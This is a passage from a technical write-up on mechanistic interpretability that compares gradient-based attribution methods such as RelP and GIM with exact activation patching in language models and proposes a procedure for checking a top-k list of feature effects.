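Separate products avoid the mixing, but they are slower than measurement. On Qwen3-8B, one product took 0.13 seconds and one exact measurement 0.009 seconds, partly because the measurements ran in batches of 16. Zhang and colleagues also timed several methods on single layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. The corrections in the table cover only the 256 neurons with the largest scores. The error is the total absolute error over all neurons divided by their total absolute effect.

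| Method | Error, names | Seconds, names | Error, facts | Seconds, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order scores | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Second-order, one step, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Second-order, four steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 | 1.76% | 131.6 |
| Integrated gradients, own paths, four points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 73.8 | 1.76% | 73.3 |
| Exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.2 | 0 | 53.4 |

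Correcting the scores of 256 neurons in four steps took longer than measuring the effect on loss of all 14,336. A researcher who suspects that a score is wrong should therefore measure that feature's effect instead of correcting its score.

### Modified backward rules

Other methods still use a single backward pass but change its propagation rules. They take about as much compute as attribution patching and can change the order of the features in any way.

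*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers and other networks. The score is still the change times a coefficient, and it still estimates the effect of patching one component. The backward pass holds constant the scale in LayerNorm, the attention weights, and the factor Φ(x) in the GeLU activation function xΦ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function. It also halves the signal through products of two inputs.

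Whether the GeLU rule or the gradient is more accurate depends on the intervention. For a neuron with input 1, the gradient is 1.08 and the rule's coefficient is 0.84. Setting the input to zero lowers the output by exactly 0.84, as the rule predicts. Raising the input from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1.11, which is closer to the gradient's prediction of 1.08 than to the rule's 0.84.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. Their method had the higher Pearson correlation with the measured effects throughout, with the largest gains for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. A Pearson correlation can be high even when smaller effects are misranked, but a gain this large almost certainly improves the top of the ranking. Because their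 method holds the attention weights constant, it gives a score of zero to any feature that acts only by changing where a head attends. Edin and colleagues criticise an earlier method for the same omission.

GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, has a different target. It estimates what happens when several interacting components change together, using three modifications:

- It holds the LayerNorm scale constant, so that other components don't appear to compensate for a missing one.
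- It halves the gradient at three kinds of product, including query times key. This turns the earlier estimate of 360 into the correct 180.
- It recomputes the attention softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights, and uses the flatter weights for the gradient.

The last change, raising the temperature, addresses redundant tokens. In the earlier example, two tokens with the same value had weights of 0.49 each, and a third token with a different value had 0.02. A temperature of 2 changes these weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. This more than doubles the slope for either redundant token, although removing one of them barely affects the output.

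GIM had the best results at the time on MIB's circuit-finding track, which removes many connections together. Results for individual heads are mixed. On 20 factual prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM lowered the median error from 4.4% to 2.6% for heads and from 35% to 31% for neurons scored at their inputs. But GIM was significantly worse than first-order scores for the most important heads on 12 of 13 model–task pairs. It lowered the top-5 overlap on single prompts in eight of nine pairs and the top-10 overlap in all nine. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the top-5 overlap fell from 46% to 24%.

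The different target explains at least part of this. A method that raises the scores of redundant components because they matter together will rank them higher than their individual effects warrant. A difference in implementation may also contribute, since Zhang and Wang say their version removes a term from the softmax's backward pass, whereas Edin and colleagues describe a change of temperature.

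### Learning from exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other scores. On a single prompt, they allow 256 measurements per layer:

1. They sort the neurons by absolute score, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight random neurons from each group.
2. They take the median remainder of these 64 neurons.
3. They measure the 192 other neurons with the largest absolute scores.
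4. They add the median remainder to the score of every neuron they haven't measured.

This method works when most remainders have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the remainders had the same sign in 43% to 51% of the prompt–layer combinations, depending on the task. The method reduced the mean error by 17% on name completion, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual recall, compared with using the same amount of time to measure the largest scores.

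The groups need to be random because the highest-scoring neurons are not representative of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median remainder of the 256 highest-scoring neurons, the error nearly doubled on name completion.

The method barely affects the ranking, because adding the same offset to all the unmeasured scores leaves their signed order unchanged. The offset can move an unmeasured neuron past a measured one, as when an offset of 0.02 raises a score of 0.29 above a measured effect of 0.30. But most unmeasured neurons have small scores, far from the top of the list. Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect with or without the offset, so the 17% to 26% reduction comes almost entirely from better estimates of the effects' sizes.

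Correcting each feature separately can change the ranking. For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues spread 1,600 measurements over 50 prompts and added each measured head's average remainder to its average score on new prompts. This method relies on similar errors recurring on the new prompts. A head's estimate moves closer to the truth only if the correction has the same sign as the true average remainder on those prompts and is less than twice as large.

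On factual recall, the errors recurred, and the correction cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%. The experiments did not establish a gain in top-ten recall on either task. In another experiment, the team learned which heads to measure. In one setting, the error fell by 11%, but top-ten recall also fell, from 99.2% to 97.0%.

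### Measuring the top of the list

As Nanda had suggested, Kramár and colleagues patch the features with the highest scores, in order. The gap condition shows when a researcher can stop. Suppose the researcher has measured the N highest-scoring features, and let eₖ be the kth largest measured effect. If no unmeasured feature's effect exceeds its score by more than ε, the top k is complete when

eₖ > s₍N+1₎ + ε

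where s₍N+1₎ is the highest remaining score. The condition contains ε only once, not twice, because the measured features have no remainder. It also shows what to measure next: any feature with a score of at least eₖ − ε could still belong in the top k. These are the features near the cut-off, and measuring them is more useful than correcting the rest of the list.

Measuring every SAE feature's effect under zero ablation may be practical because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, only the active features need a forward pass. If 50 features are active at each of 100 tokens, 5,000 forward passes are enough to measure every nonzero effect on the prompt. This shortcut does not apply to OpenAI's mean ablation, which changes the projection along a direction even when the SAE feature is off.

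### Sampling the rest

A researcher can estimate ε by measuring the effects of a random sample of low-scoring features. This detects common errors much better than rare ones. If none of 3,000 sampled features has an effect above some threshold, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the others do. With two million features, nearly 2,000 important ones could still be missing from the list.

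The sampling check by Kramár and colleagues gets information about every feature from each run. They leave out the features with the highest scores and patch random subsets of the rest, including each feature with probability p. A feature's estimated effect is the average result of runs that included it minus the average result of runs that didn't. For a threshold θ, they then compute

t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error

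A large t rules out an effect of θ or more for that feature. The smallest θ that the test rules out for every remaining feature is an upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking missed. In one test on Pythia-12B, this limit identified the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, the ranking missed no large effect, and the limit kept falling with more runs.

The check's precision depends on the sizes of the remaining features' effects, Δ. If effects add up and all m runs use the same prompt, the standard error is about √(ΣΔ²/m). If √(ΣΔ²) is 0.5, then 40,000 runs give a standard error of 0.0025. Among two million features, the largest estimate expected by chance is about five standard errors, so the 95% limit on a missed effect would be roughly 0.017, and the check could rule out an effect of 0.02 but not one of 0.01.

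Interactions bias the estimates, because each run patches many features together. Kramár and colleagues show that the bias is p times the sum of the feature's interactions with the others. With p = 0.1, a feature with an effect of 0.05 and interactions that sum to −0.5 would have an expected estimate of zero. A smaller p reduces this bias.

### A procedure for a top-k list

The following procedure is for the k largest positive effects. For a ranking by absolute effect, use absolute values throughout.

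1. Fix the intervention, the output measure and k, and compute all the scores. For neurons, take the score after the activation function, and for queries and keys, recompute the attention weights exactly.
2. Measure the N highest-scoring features, with N several times k. Record eₖ, the kth largest measured effect.
3. Measure a random sample of the remaining features, including some from every layer and component type. Let ε be the largest amount by which an effect exceeds its score.
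4. Check whether eₖ > s₍N+1₎ + ε. If not, measure every remaining feature with a score of at least eₖ − ε, then update eₖ.
5. Patch random subsets of the features that are still unmeasured. If the upper limit on their effects is below eₖ, accept the list at that confidence level. Otherwise, measure the features with the largest estimates and repeat the check.

For example, suppose k = 100, N = 400, e₁₀₀ is 0.020 and the 401st score is 0.012. If ε is 0.003, no remaining feature should exceed 0.015, and the list passes step 4. If ε is 0.010, the limit is 0.022, so the researcher has to measure every remaining feature that scores 0.010 or more. A sample of 300 features can miss larger errors in up to about 1% of the rest, so step 5 is necessary even when the gap looks large.
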